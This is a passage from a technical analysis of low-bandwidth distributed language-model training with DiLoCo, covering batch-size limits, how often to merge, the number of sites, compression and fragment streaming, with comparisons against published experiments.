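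But Epoch AI's run is far outside the range of the experiments. Their largest model had 3.3 billion parameters, and their largest dataset had about 550 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of 2,000 trillion. The uncertainty is clearer in estimates of the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed number of tokens and is usually smaller than the critical one. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) estimates it as 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, and compares this formula with three earlier ones. At 2,000 trillion training tokens, Schaipp's formula gives about 300 million tokens per batch, or 1.3 seconds per step in a 100-day run. The four formulas range from 45 million to 2.9 billion tokens per batch, or 0.2 to 12.5 seconds per step.

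The limit also depends on the optimizer. Schaipp's results are for AdamW, and he notes that others have found that Muon, a newer optimizer, allows larger batches. In DiLoCo, each site takes its own inner steps, so the critical batch size limits the tokens per site. Whether the sites' combined batch can exceed it depends on how well the merge combines their work, which has to be tested with different numbers of sites.

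### How large a model a fixed link can support

The number of parameters, N, cancels only if the site's computing power stays the same, and developers usually give larger models more of it. Under a common rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Total computation then grows with the square of N, so the cluster's computing power must grow at the same rate for training to finish in the same time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the resulting maximum step time as run length × batch size / (20 × N).

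If a developer moves from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, follows this rule, always trains at the critical batch size and keeps the length of the run fixed, each merge carries 10 times as much data and each step is about 3.5 times shorter. The required bandwidth therefore rises about 35-fold.

Epoch AI used similar reasoning to estimate how much larger a model than INTELLECT-1 the same links could support. With full overlap, the 7-minute merge could have taken as long as the 38 minutes of computing, so it might seem that the model could be 38/7, or 5.4, times larger. But a larger model would also have a larger cluster, which would shorten the computing time. For a model n times larger:

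1. The data per merge is n times larger, so the transfer takes 7 × n minutes.
2. The computation per token grows by a factor of n, and Epoch AI assumes that the batch grows by n^0.3.
3. The cluster is n² times as powerful, so a round takes 38 × n^1.3 / n² minutes, which is 38 / n^0.7.
4. The link is just fast enough when the two times are equal, which means that n^1.7 = 38/7 = 5.43.

This gives n = 2.7. Epoch AI publishes the same answer, which matches the correct figure of 38 minutes in its text. The 35 minutes in its final equation would give 2.6. At n = 2.7, the computing and the transfer would each take about 19 minutes. Total computation grows with n², so the larger run would use 7.3 times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI rounds this down in the body of its article to a model twice as large with 4 times the computation. If the batch grows with the exponent 0.462 instead of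 0.3, n is 3.0 and the run uses 9 times as much computing as INTELLECT-1.

In general, the size of the largest trainable model grows with link speed to the power 1/1.7, or about 0.59. A link 10 times as fast supports a model about 3.9 times as large, trained with 15 times as much computation. Compressing the data has the same effect as a faster link. The same article estimates that cutting traffic 8-fold, by sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 8 and only a quarter of the values, would allow a model 8 times as large, trained with 64 times as much computation. That estimate leaves out the growth of the cluster. The derivation above, which includes it, gives a model 3.4 times as large and 12 times as much computation.

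The limit also assumes that the run has to finish on time. If INTELLECT-1's operators had kept the same chips and spent longer training a model n times larger, the computing time per round would have grown by a factor of n^1.3, faster than the transfer time. The link would have constrained larger models less, but a model 2.7 times larger would have taken 7.3 times as long to train. Epoch AI observes that training runs rarely last more than six months, because developers don't want to release a model that is already out of date.

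## How Many Inner Steps and Sites a Run Can Tolerate

A developer can merge the model copies less often to save bandwidth, or add sites to gain computing power. But either change can make the finished model worse, which wastes part of the computation.

Researchers usually measure a model's quality by its loss on text it hasn't trained on. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.71 is a perplexity of 15, the same uncertainty as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

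### The 2023 result at H = 500

Douillard and colleagues tested the original DiLoCo on models with 60 to 400 million parameters. In their main experiment, eight sites trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500 and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same amount of computation and 500 times the traffic reached 15.30.

The comparison somewhat favors DiLoCo, because the data-parallel run pooled the eight sites' batches into one eight times the standard size, probably more than such a small model could use well. Ordinary training with the standard batch and eight times as many steps, which is the same amount of computation, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. DiLoCo was therefore the better of the two fast methods, but the slower run got a better result from the same computation.

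The researchers also varied H from 50 to 2,000. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut traffic to a twentieth and increased perplexity by 2.9 percent. Merging more often than every 500 steps improved the model only slightly.

Adding more sites brought diminishing returns. Each site took the same number of steps regardless of how many there were, so 64 sites did eight times as much computing as 8, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. This was partly because the model was small for the amount of text. Each site processed about 34 billion tokens, more than 200 per parameter, so the model could learn little from the extra text.

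### Scaling laws at H = 30

Charles and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight sites, merged the sites' models every 30 steps, and tuned the batch size and learning rates for each combination. All runs at a given model size used the same number of tokens, so adding sites divided the work without increasing it. Tuning models of 4 and 10 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used settings predicted by formulas fitted to the smaller runs.

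The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data-parallel training:

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
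| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

With eight sites, the gap to data-parallel training shrank from 3.9 percent in the smallest model to 1.1 percent at 2.4 billion parameters. Training across two sites performed about as well as data-parallel training starting at 335 million parameters, and slightly better starting at 2.4 billion.

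The M = 1 column is for a single site, which has no other site to merge with but still applies DiLoCo's outer optimizer to its own progress every 30 steps. This beat data-parallel training at every size, so DiLoCo's good results come partly from the extra optimizer, which a data-parallel run could also use. Compared with M = 1, the 2.4-billion-parameter model was 0.3 percent worse with two sites and 1.5 percent worse with eight.

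It is tempting to assume that the gap will vanish in larger models. The study's fitted formulas imply that four sites draw level with data-parallel training at about 4 billion parameters and eight sites at about 10 billion. But the four-site runs did not draw level. Their gap was 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. (The paper lists 0.18 percent at 4 billion, but its losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give 0.27.)

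In the largest runs, the differences between methods are too small to show which is better. With one site and 10 billion parameters, choosing the settings by a different formula changed the loss from 2.086 to 2.103, or 0.8 percent, which is more than any gap between methods at that size.

The study also shows that the best combined batch size grows roughly with M^0.34, where M is the number of sites. Eight sites together should therefore use a batch only about twice as large as one site would, so each site processes about a quarter as many tokens per step as a site training alone. If a developer goes from two sites to eight, with the same chips at each, and always uses the best batch size, each step takes 40 percent as long and the traffic factor rises from 1 to 1.75. Together these changes raise the required rate, R, by a factor of 4.4. In practice the increase can be smaller, because DiLoCo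 loses little quality with batches above the best size.

### Longer rounds

Charles and colleagues also tried H = 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300. Merging after every step gave the worst loss. From H = 5 upward, loss rose with H, but it rose less in larger models, and they concluded that large models can merge quite infrequently. They retuned the outer learning rate for each H. The best value rose with H and M but hardly changed with model size, so developers can tune it on a small model.

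*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite trend. Raising H to 1,000 had little effect on a 160-million-parameter model but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters noticeably worse. The two results may be compatible, since 1,000 steps is more than three times the longest round in the scaling-law study. The smaller models also trained on different datasets, so the data could explain some of the difference that the paper attributes to size.

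Raising H can do a lot of damage. One variant in the same paper spends less time waiting for merges and leaves the copies somewhat different from each other. Its perplexity rose from 19.4 at H = 100 to 23.2 at H = 500, a 6 percent increase in loss. The paper describes the variant's gap to ordinary DiLoCo as small at each H.

The timing of merges matters as well as their number. *AutoLoCo* (2026) tests a method that sets merge times during training. With eight sites, a 215-million-parameter model and 50,000 steps, ordinary DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.802 with 100 merges, while the adaptive method reached 2.784 with 73. The adaptive method's rounds averaged about 685 steps, but a developer can't simply use that average in the formula for R, because the link has to be fast enough for the shortest rounds or the chips will wait.

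### More sites and more text

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* extends the evidence to 16 sites and much longer training, with H = 24. It mostly reports benchmark scores, averaged over seven text tests and seven image tests, and not loss. With eight sites and no hardware failures, the scores were:

| Model | Training tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: DiLoCo | Images: data-parallel | Images: DiLoCo |
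|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion parameters | 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 2 billion parameters | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion parameters | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion parameters | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

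The text scores are nearly the same. On images, DiLoCo scored lower in most of the shorter runs and higher in the longest, which the paper presents as a sign that DiLoCo benefits more from extra text. The evidence for this is thin, because differences of under a point probably mean little. In another experiment, the image score of data-parallel training varied between 58.5 and 59.4 when only the simulated hardware failures changed.

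With the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 billion tokens, text scores were 55.1, 55.9, 54.4 and 54.5 for two, four, eight and 16 sites. Image scores were 36.8, 36.8, 37.6 and 33.6. The only notable drop is in the image score at 16 sites, and the paper suggests that larger models and more text would reduce it.

The same paper offers a reason why merging gets harder with more sites. The sites' outer gradients are almost at right angles to each other, so they partly cancel when averaged. If each has length 1, the average over M sites is about 1/√M long, which is 0.71 for two sites and 0.25 for 16. Each merge therefore moves the model less unless the outer optimizer compensates. This fits Charles and colleagues' finding that the best outer learning rate rises with M. Google's researchers averaged the lengths and directions separately, which kept the merged update at full length. At 16 sites,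 this raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

Scores before fine-tuning may not predict how models perform after it. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most research compares loss and perplexity and rarely looks at performance after fine-tuning. Its DiLoCo models were already worse than data-parallel ones before fine-tuning. When Google's team fine-tuned its 5-billion-parameter models, DiLoCo was ahead on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but behind on a broad knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4).

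### Converting a loss gap into extra compute

A loss that is 1 percent higher sounds harmless, but loss falls very slowly as computation grows, so even a small gap can be expensive. The scaling-law study provides what we need to convert one into the other:

1. The models follow Chinchilla scaling (20 tokens per parameter), so total computation is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N².
2. The data-parallel losses roughly follow L = 18.129 × N^−0.0953.
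3. N grows with the square root of C, so L is proportional to C^−0.0477.
4. Turning this around, a loss that is r times as high corresponds to r^21 times less computation, since 1/0.0477 is about 21.

For eight sites at 2.4 billion parameters, r is 2.351/2.326 = 1.0107, and 1.0107^21 is 1.25. Data-parallel training could have matched the resulting model with 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the computation, so the eight sites were worth about 6.4. As a rule of thumb, making up for a 1 percent higher loss takes about 23 percent more compute.

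| Parameters | Loss gap with eight sites | Equivalent compute factor | Eight sites are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.9% | 2.2 | 3.6 sites |
| 180 million | 2.3% | 1.6 | 4.9 sites |
| 550 million | 1.7% | 1.4 | 5.6 sites |
| 2.4 billion | 1.1% | 1.25 | 6.4 sites |

Making up the same percentage gap in loss probably takes a larger percentage increase in compute for larger models. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, data-parallel loss fell only 6 percent for 6.25 times the compute, which makes the exponent about 30 instead of 21. At that exponent, making up each 1 percent of loss takes about 34 percent more compute. Some of this increase may come from imperfect settings, since the researchers didn't tune the two largest models. With four sites at 10 billion parameters, making up the 0.29 percent gap takes 6 percent more compute with the lower exponent and 9 percent more with the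 higher one.

In this conversion, the extra computation goes into both a larger model and more text. A developer who keeps the model the same size and only trains it for longer would need a different amount of extra computation.

### Extrapolating to 10,000 sites

Epoch AI interprets the scaling-law study as showing that going from one site to eight is like dividing the available compute by 1.5. It estimates that, "naively," training across 10,000 sites would need 6 times as much computation as centralized training.

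The factor of 1.5 is reasonable for models of about 300 to 550 million parameters. It is too high for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, where eight sites needed 1.25 times the compute of data-parallel training, or about 1.35 times that of a single site with the outer optimizer.

The factor of 6 comes from assuming that it grows as a power of M, the number of sites. If the factor is 1.5 at eight sites, it grows as M^0.195 and reaches 6.0 at 10,000. This result depends heavily on the value at eight sites. Starting from 1.25 gives 2.7 at 10,000 sites. The study's combined formula for loss, which covers all sizes and numbers of sites, gives 1.6 at eight sites and almost 9 at 10,000.

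The assumption that compute grows as a power of M also looks doubtful, because every doubling of the sites would then raise compute by the same percentage. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one site to two raised it by 6 percent, from two to four by 8 percent, and from four to eight by 19 percent. The smaller models show the same pattern. If it continued, 10,000 sites would need far more than 6 times the compute. Better merging, such as averaging lengths and directions separately, could slow this growth.

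The data stop at eight sites, which is three doublings from one. Reaching 10,000 sites takes more than 13 doublings, so about three quarters of the extrapolation lies outside the data. The factor of 6 is a guess, and probably too low for the methods in the study. The evidence is much better for four or eight sites, where adding sites is clearly worthwhile. Even with a 19 percent penalty per doubling, going from four sites to eight yields 1.7 times as much useful computation.

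### A procedure for choosing H

Because loss generally rises with H, a developer should choose the smallest H that the link allows:

1. Measure the speed W that each site can sustain in both directions, and work out f, N × b and t. Use the shortest step time expected during the run.
2. Calculate H = f × N × b / (W × t). If the sites stop computing during merges, multiply by u / (1 − u) for the desired utilization u.
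3. If the result is 1 or less, use data-parallel training. DiLoCo with H = 1 had the worst loss in the scaling-law study.
4. Compare H with the published experiments. Values up to about 30 have good support with up to eight sites. Values of 100 to 500 have worked in some studies and done badly in others, and 1,000 or more is risky.
5. Train small models of at least two sizes with the planned H and M, and compare them with well-tuned data-parallel runs. Two sizes show whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale.
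6. Raise the ratio of the losses to the power of 21, and again to the power of 30, to get a range for the extra compute. Compare its cost with the cost of a faster link.

In the earlier example, a 100-billion-parameter model on four sites needed an H of at least 160 over a 5 Gbit/s link with full overlap. If the sites instead stop for merges and the developer wants 95 percent utilization, H must be at least 3,040. That is longer than any round in these experiments, so the developer needs overlap.

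Without pilot runs, the published results give only a rough estimate of the extra compute. The 10-billion-parameter model needed 6 to 9 percent more compute with four sites at H = 30. For longer rounds, the most convenient guide is the 2023 experiment, where going from H = 50 to H = 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent, equivalent to about 1 percent higher loss and 25 percent more compute. Since H = 160 is much nearer to 50 than to 1,000, the total extra compute should be between 6 and 36 percent, unless large models tolerate long rounds as badly as *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* suggests.

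The four sites have about 224 racks of GPUs, so the extra compute is equivalent to 13 to 80 more racks. Merging every 30 steps would avoid most of the uncertainty and would need a 27 Gbit/s link, about a fifteenth as fast as a single 400 Gbit/s network port. If the developer can't get that link, sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 would lower the minimum H over the 5 Gbit/s link to 40, provided the compression doesn't damage the model.

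## Sending Fewer Bits and Spreading Them Over Time

Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 cuts the required rate, R, to a quarter. Quadrupling H would do the same, but compression lets the sites keep merging as often as before. Developers can also shrink the message by sending only some of the parameters. Training during the transfer and sending the model in pieces don't change R, but without them a run needs a link much faster than R.

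### Training during the transfer

If the sites stop training during the merge, reaching 95 percent utilization requires a link 19 times as fast as R. Overlapping the merge with training removes that multiplier, although each site still sends the same amount of data per round.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports simulations that fit this. Eight sites train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with H = 100. If they stop training during merges, a 200 Mbit/s link keeps the chips busy 53 percent of the time. Since u = W/(W + R), R must be 177 Mbit/s. With full overlap, 200 Mbit/s should be enough for full utilization, and 100 Mbit/s should give 100/177, or 56 percent. The paper lists the same two utilization values.

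The drawback is that the merged model arrives late. In Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 method from Douillard and colleagues, a site sends its outer gradient and trains for a few more steps before it receives the average. The merged model doesn't include those extra steps, so the site has to reconcile two versions. In the toy case with one parameter, site A ended the round at 8.8 and plain averaging gave 9.0. Suppose A has reached 8.7 by the time the 9.0 arrives. It can switch to 9.0 and lose its recent progress, or average the two and continue from 8.85.

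Douillard and colleagues tried both on a 500-million-parameter model, with overlaps of 1 to 20 steps. With overlaps of up to 10 steps, loss rose by less than 0.2 percent, equivalent to at most 4 to 6 percent more compute. They recommend no more than 5 steps, because longer overlaps hardly raised utilization in their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model. With more sites, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found that taking the merged value and discarding local progress worked best.

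An overlap of only 5 steps out of 100, however, is of little use when each site sends the whole model at once. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model on four sites, with H = 100 and 3-second steps, each site must send 2.4 trillion bits. A 5-step overlap gives it 15 seconds to do so, which requires a 160 Gbit/s link. That is slightly more than the 152 Gbit/s needed for 95 percent utilization if training stops for each merge.

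*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* overlaps the merge with the entire next round. Each site applies the outer optimizer to its own outer gradient and starts the next round from the result. The sites average these results in the background, and the average becomes the base for the next outer update. No site discards steps, but the sites start each round from different parameters, which makes their outer gradients noisier. After 30 billion tokens, perplexity was 15.91, compared with 15.52 for ordinary DiLoCo. The loss was 0.9 percent higher, which would take roughly 21 percent more compute to make up.

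Whether this is a good trade depends on the speed of the link. At 200 Mbit/s, the paper estimates that training on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks with this method and 29 weeks with ordinary DiLoCo. Adding 21 percent for the extra compute raises the 16 weeks to only 19. At 2 Gbit/s, ordinary DiLoCo would already keep the chips busy 92 percent of the time, so the extra compute would take more time than the overlap saves.

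### Sending the model in pieces

Streaming DiLoCo also splits the model into fragments of three layers each and merges them at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, the first merges at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between merges, so the total traffic per round doesn't change, but the largest single message is smaller, an eighth as large for a model with 24 layers.

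Fragments make a short overlap useful. Suppose the model has P fragments and each has τ steps to arrive. A new fragment leaves every H/P steps. If τ is at least that long, the link always has something to send and can run at R. If it is shorter, the link sits idle between fragments and has to be faster:

W = R × H / (P × τ), when P × τ is less than H

In the four-site example, 20 fragments and an overlap of 5 steps give P × τ = 100 = H, so the link needs 8 Gbit/s instead of 160 Gbit/s.

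This formula also explains most of the gap between R and the speeds that Douillard and colleagues simulated. The table assumes two sites, 4 bits per parameter, H = 100 and two steps for each fragment to arrive:

| Parameters | Fragments | R | Speed from the formula | Simulated speed for 95–99% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8 | 0.4 Gbit/s | 2.5 Gbit/s | 2.0–3.0 Gbit/s |
| 10 billion | 16 | 0.5 Gbit/s | 1.6 Gbit/s | 1.4–1.7 Gbit/s |
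| 100 billion | 36 | 0.8 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s | 1.1–1.4 Gbit/s |

The two steps are a guess that fits. The researchers' training runs used an overlap of one step, but a site doesn't need an updated layer until its next forward pass reaches that layer, which leaves some extra time. This extra time probably also explains why fragments help in the simulation even when training pauses to synchronize them. For the 100-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and 95 percent utilization, fragments alone cut the required bandwidth from 49 to 11 Gbit/s, and overlap cut it further to 5.2 Gbit/s.

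Dividing a model by layers is awkward because it may have fewer layers than the round has steps, which leaves the link idle on some steps. Decoupled DiLoCo instead divides the model by individual tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a layer. It sorts the tensors by size and puts each one in whichever fragment is smallest so far. With 24 fragments and H = 24, one fragment is sent at every step. The fragments are similar in size except for the one holding the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers. The table is a single tensor, so its fragment is much larger than the rest. Splitting tensors would fix this and worked about as well in early tests, but Decoupled DiLoCo rejected it as too complicated.

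The simulated link speeds look too low. For a 5-billion-parameter model at two sites, with 1-second steps and 16 bits, R is 3.3 Gbit/s, but the simulation reaches 95 percent utilization at 1.9 Gbit/s, which is enough to carry only 57 percent of the data. Two fragments are always in transit, and the simulator may give each one the full link speed. That would halve the requirement to 1.7 Gbit/s, close to the simulated value. The result for eight sites is too low by a similar ratio (3.3 Gbit/s, against an R of 5.8), so R is the safer estimate.

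Using fragments seems to reduce quality only slightly. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on images with tensor-based fragments of equal size, and 55.3 and 35.5 with layer-based ones. FedPart, a similar method that another group developed at about the same time, does much worse. It trains only the layers about to merge and freezes the rest. When Douillard and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer model, loss rose by 20 percent, because most of the computation no longer changed any parameters.

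Fragments also save memory. Ordinary DiLoCo has to store the parameters from the start of the round and the outer optimizer's momentum, which takes 67 percent more memory than data-parallel training. With fragments, the chips need these values only for the layers that are merging, and the rest can stay in the host computer's memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the extra memory on the chips falls to about 2 percent.

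### Fewer bits per number

Lower precision reduces b. The 4-bit format in Streaming DiLoCo has one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so every number is rounded to plus or minus one of eight powers of two. The sites use this format only for the messages they send, and still compute gradients and add up the incoming numbers in 32 bits.

The full method combines 4-bit messages, fragments, a one-step overlap and H = 100. Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way at two sites and compared it with data-parallel training:

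| Training tokens | Loss: data-parallel | Loss: Streaming DiLoCo | Time at 1 Gbit/s: data-parallel | Time at 1 Gbit/s: Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 109 hours | 0.88 hours |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 438 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1,097 hours | 8.75 hours |

The shortest run exchanged 441 terabits with data-parallel training and 1.1 terabits with Streaming DiLoCo. The paper labels these totals as terabytes, but the times it reports are consistent only with terabits. Sending 441 terabytes at 1 Gbit/s would take 980 hours, nine times the paper's figure.

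The Decoupled DiLoCo researchers looked for the point at which precision becomes too low. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, with simulated hardware failures, and changed only the number of bits:

| Bits per parameter | Loss compared with 16 bits | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | +32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
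| 1 | +83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

At 4 bits, offsetting the higher loss would take 2 or 3 percent more compute. The drop in image score is a minor concern because it occurred on all seven tests, although one test accounts for about half of it. At 2 bits, the model is close to useless.

The sudden collapse probably comes from rounding. Two bits can represent only four values, and a few large changes can set the scale for all the others. Most changes are much smaller and round to zero. If a parameter needs a small change in the same direction every round, the other sites never receive any of it.

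### Keeping the remainder

Error feedback is a way to stop those small pushes from disappearing. Each site stores the difference between what it wanted to send and what it actually sent, and adds that remainder to its next outer gradient. Suppose a site can send only whole numbers, and one parameter's outer gradient is 0.4 in every round:

| Round | Outer gradient plus old remainder | Sent | New remainder |
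|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

After five rounds, the site has sent 2, which is exactly five times 0.4. Without error feedback it would have sent nothing.

Two other methods from 2025 use error feedback and compress much further. In MuLoCo, Thérien and colleagues replaced AdamW with Muon as the inner optimizer and reported almost no loss of quality at 2 bits per value. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites MuLoCo as a more advanced form of compression. SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien, Lidin and colleagues introduced in *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*, sends only 1 to 3 percent of the values, each at 2 bits. They reported that it beat full-precision DiLoCo.

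One group severely degraded a model by sending every value at 2 bits, while another sent about one value in fifty at 2 bits and improved on the baseline. Error feedback is the most obvious explanation for the difference, since neither Google paper describes using it. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the groups also used different models, round lengths and rounding methods, and the Google test included simulated hardware failures.

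Error feedback requires each site to store one more number per parameter, though the site can keep these numbers off the chips between merges. It also makes small changes arrive rounds late, when they may no longer suit the model. If a site drops out for good, its unsent remainders are lost.

### Sending only the largest changes

SparseLoCo's approach of sending only the largest changes is called top-k sparsification. It reduces the number of parameters sent, but the receiver also has to know which parameters the values belong to, so every value needs an address:

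bits per parameter = share of values sent × (bits per value + bits per address)

Suppose a site divides its outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest from each block at 2 bits each. Each value also needs a 12-bit address giving its position in the block, so it takes 14 bits in total. This averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 73 times less than sending every parameter at 16 bits. The saving would be 512 times, 64 from sparsity multiplied by 8 from precision, if the addresses took no space, but they take up most of the message. A perfect encoding would need about 7.4 bits per address and raise the saving to 109 times.

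The same problem affects Epoch AI's estimate that sending a quarter of the values, at 4 bits instead of 8, cuts traffic 8-fold. If each site picks its own quarter, the simplest way to identify the values is to add one bit per parameter showing whether it was sent. The message then averages 2 bits per parameter instead of 1, so traffic falls 4-fold.

Sites can avoid sending addresses by agreeing in advance on a random selection of values, but this was the worst option that Douillard and colleagues tested. Sending only the largest values worked better, but was still clearly worse than sending every value at 4 bits. Their result doesn't contradict SparseLoCo's, because they didn't use error feedback and so lost any value that wasn't sent.

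### Why compressed updates are hard to add up

The traffic factor for a ring, 2(M − 1)/M, assumes that a partial sum is no larger than one site's data. This is true at 16 bits, where each site adds its numbers and passes on a sum of the same size. When the numbers are compressed, a partial sum can be larger than one site's data.

The sum of several 4-bit numbers generally doesn't fit into 4 bits. Two sites can avoid this problem by sending each other their updates and adding them locally. With more sites, they can either round the partial sums again, which adds error, or send each original update to every other site. In the second case, each of M sites sends M − 1 copies of its update at 4 bits. At eight sites that is 28 bits per parameter, the same as a 16-bit ring needs. The Decoupled DiLoCo simulation shows a nearly 4-fold reduction at eight sites, from 3.3 to 0.84 Gbit/s, so the simulated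 sums must also be sent at 4 bits.

For sparse updates the problem is worse, because each site picks different parameters. If eight sites each send 1 parameter in 64, their sum may contain 8 in 64. A ring would carry a larger message at every stage. The simplest alternative is for each site to download every other site's update and do the addition itself, so the traffic it receives grows with M − 1:

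rate received = (M − 1) × N × bits per parameter / (H × t)

With the 0.22-bit updates from above, each site receives this much per merge:

| Sites (M) | Sparse updates: bits received per parameter | Ring at 4 bits | Ring at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 7 | 28 |
| 32 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 31 |
| 128 | 28 | 7.9 | 32 |

Sparse updates lose their advantage over a 4-bit ring at about 37 sites and over a 16-bit ring at about 146, because sparse traffic keeps growing as sites join while the ring's traffic levels off.

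Each site can upload its update once to shared storage, from which the others download it. Its upload is then 0.22 bits per parameter regardless of the number of sites, which suits home connections because their uploads are slow. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, used SparseLoCo. But with M sites, the storage service has to deliver M × (M − 1) updates per merge, so shared storage moves the traffic to another network without reducing it.

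A server could instead add up the updates and return one result. With many sites the sum is no longer sparse, so beyond about 74 sites, each site would download less data by fetching the full average at 16 bits than by fetching all the separate updates. The server could also keep only the largest values of the sum, but that discards information a second time.

### Which savings multiply

Savings multiply if they change different terms in R. Longer rounds and fewer bits per parameter do. Overlap and fragments only bring the necessary speed down toward R, so once the link is running at R, more of either doesn't help. For the 100-billion-parameter model on four sites, with H = 100 and 3-second steps, the link speeds are:

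| Method | Link speed |
|---|---|
| Training stops for the merge, 16 bits, 95% utilization | 152 Gbit/s |
| Overlap of 5 steps, whole model at once | 160 Gbit/s |
| Overlap of 5 steps, 20 fragments | 8 Gbit/s |
| The same at 4 bits, with sums also at 4 bits | 2 Gbit/s |
| The same with 1 value in 64 at 2 bits, plus addresses | 0.22 Gbit/s received |

If the four sites exchanged their 4-bit updates directly instead of passing on sums, they would need 4 Gbit/s instead of 2.

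For the 1-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues report 400 times fewer bits in total (100 from H and 4 from precision) and an 8 times lower peak. The 8 comes from fragments, which don't reduce the total, so the two savings don't multiply to 3,200. Fragments and lower precision together make the peak 32 times lower than sending the whole model at once at 16 bits.

In their simulation, the link speed needed for 95 percent utilization falls by a factor of 111 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 355 for the 100-billion-parameter model, which has more fragments. These factors, rather than the two earlier figures, are the savings in link speed.

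The reductions in model quality also add up, and they are harder to predict than the bandwidth savings. Douillard and colleagues tested the whole combination on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The largest had a loss of 2.26, compared with 2.25 for data-parallel training. That gap of 0.01 corresponds to 10 to 14 percent more compute, but because the losses are rounded to two decimals, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.02.

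The data reduction from sparse methods also depends on the number of sites. The example update is 73 times smaller than a 16-bit one, and with two sites, each site receives 73 times less data than in a 16-bit ring. The reduction falls to 18 times with eight sites and 4.6 times with 32.

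## Checking the Calculation Against Published Runs

When sites stop computing to merge, the formula also gives their waiting time per round as f × N × b / W seconds, where W is the link speed. Testing this requires a run whose operators published both the link speed and the measured waiting time, and few have. Some published only the waiting time, from which we can work out a link speed but can't check it. Others deliberately slowed down a fast network or simulated the network.

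### OpenDiLoCo

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters at four sites in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each site was a single server with eight H100 chips, and each came from a different cloud provider. They measured speeds of 127 to 935 Mbit/s between every pair of sites. The sites synchronized every 500 steps at 16 bits per parameter, and the 500 steps took about 67.5 minutes, or 8.1 seconds each.

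With four sites, the traffic factor is 1.5, so each site sends 26.4 Gbit per merge. This averages 6.5 Mbit/s over the round, about a twentieth of the slowest link's bandwidth. Data-parallel training would have needed 3.3 Gbit/s, more than three times the bandwidth of the fastest link.

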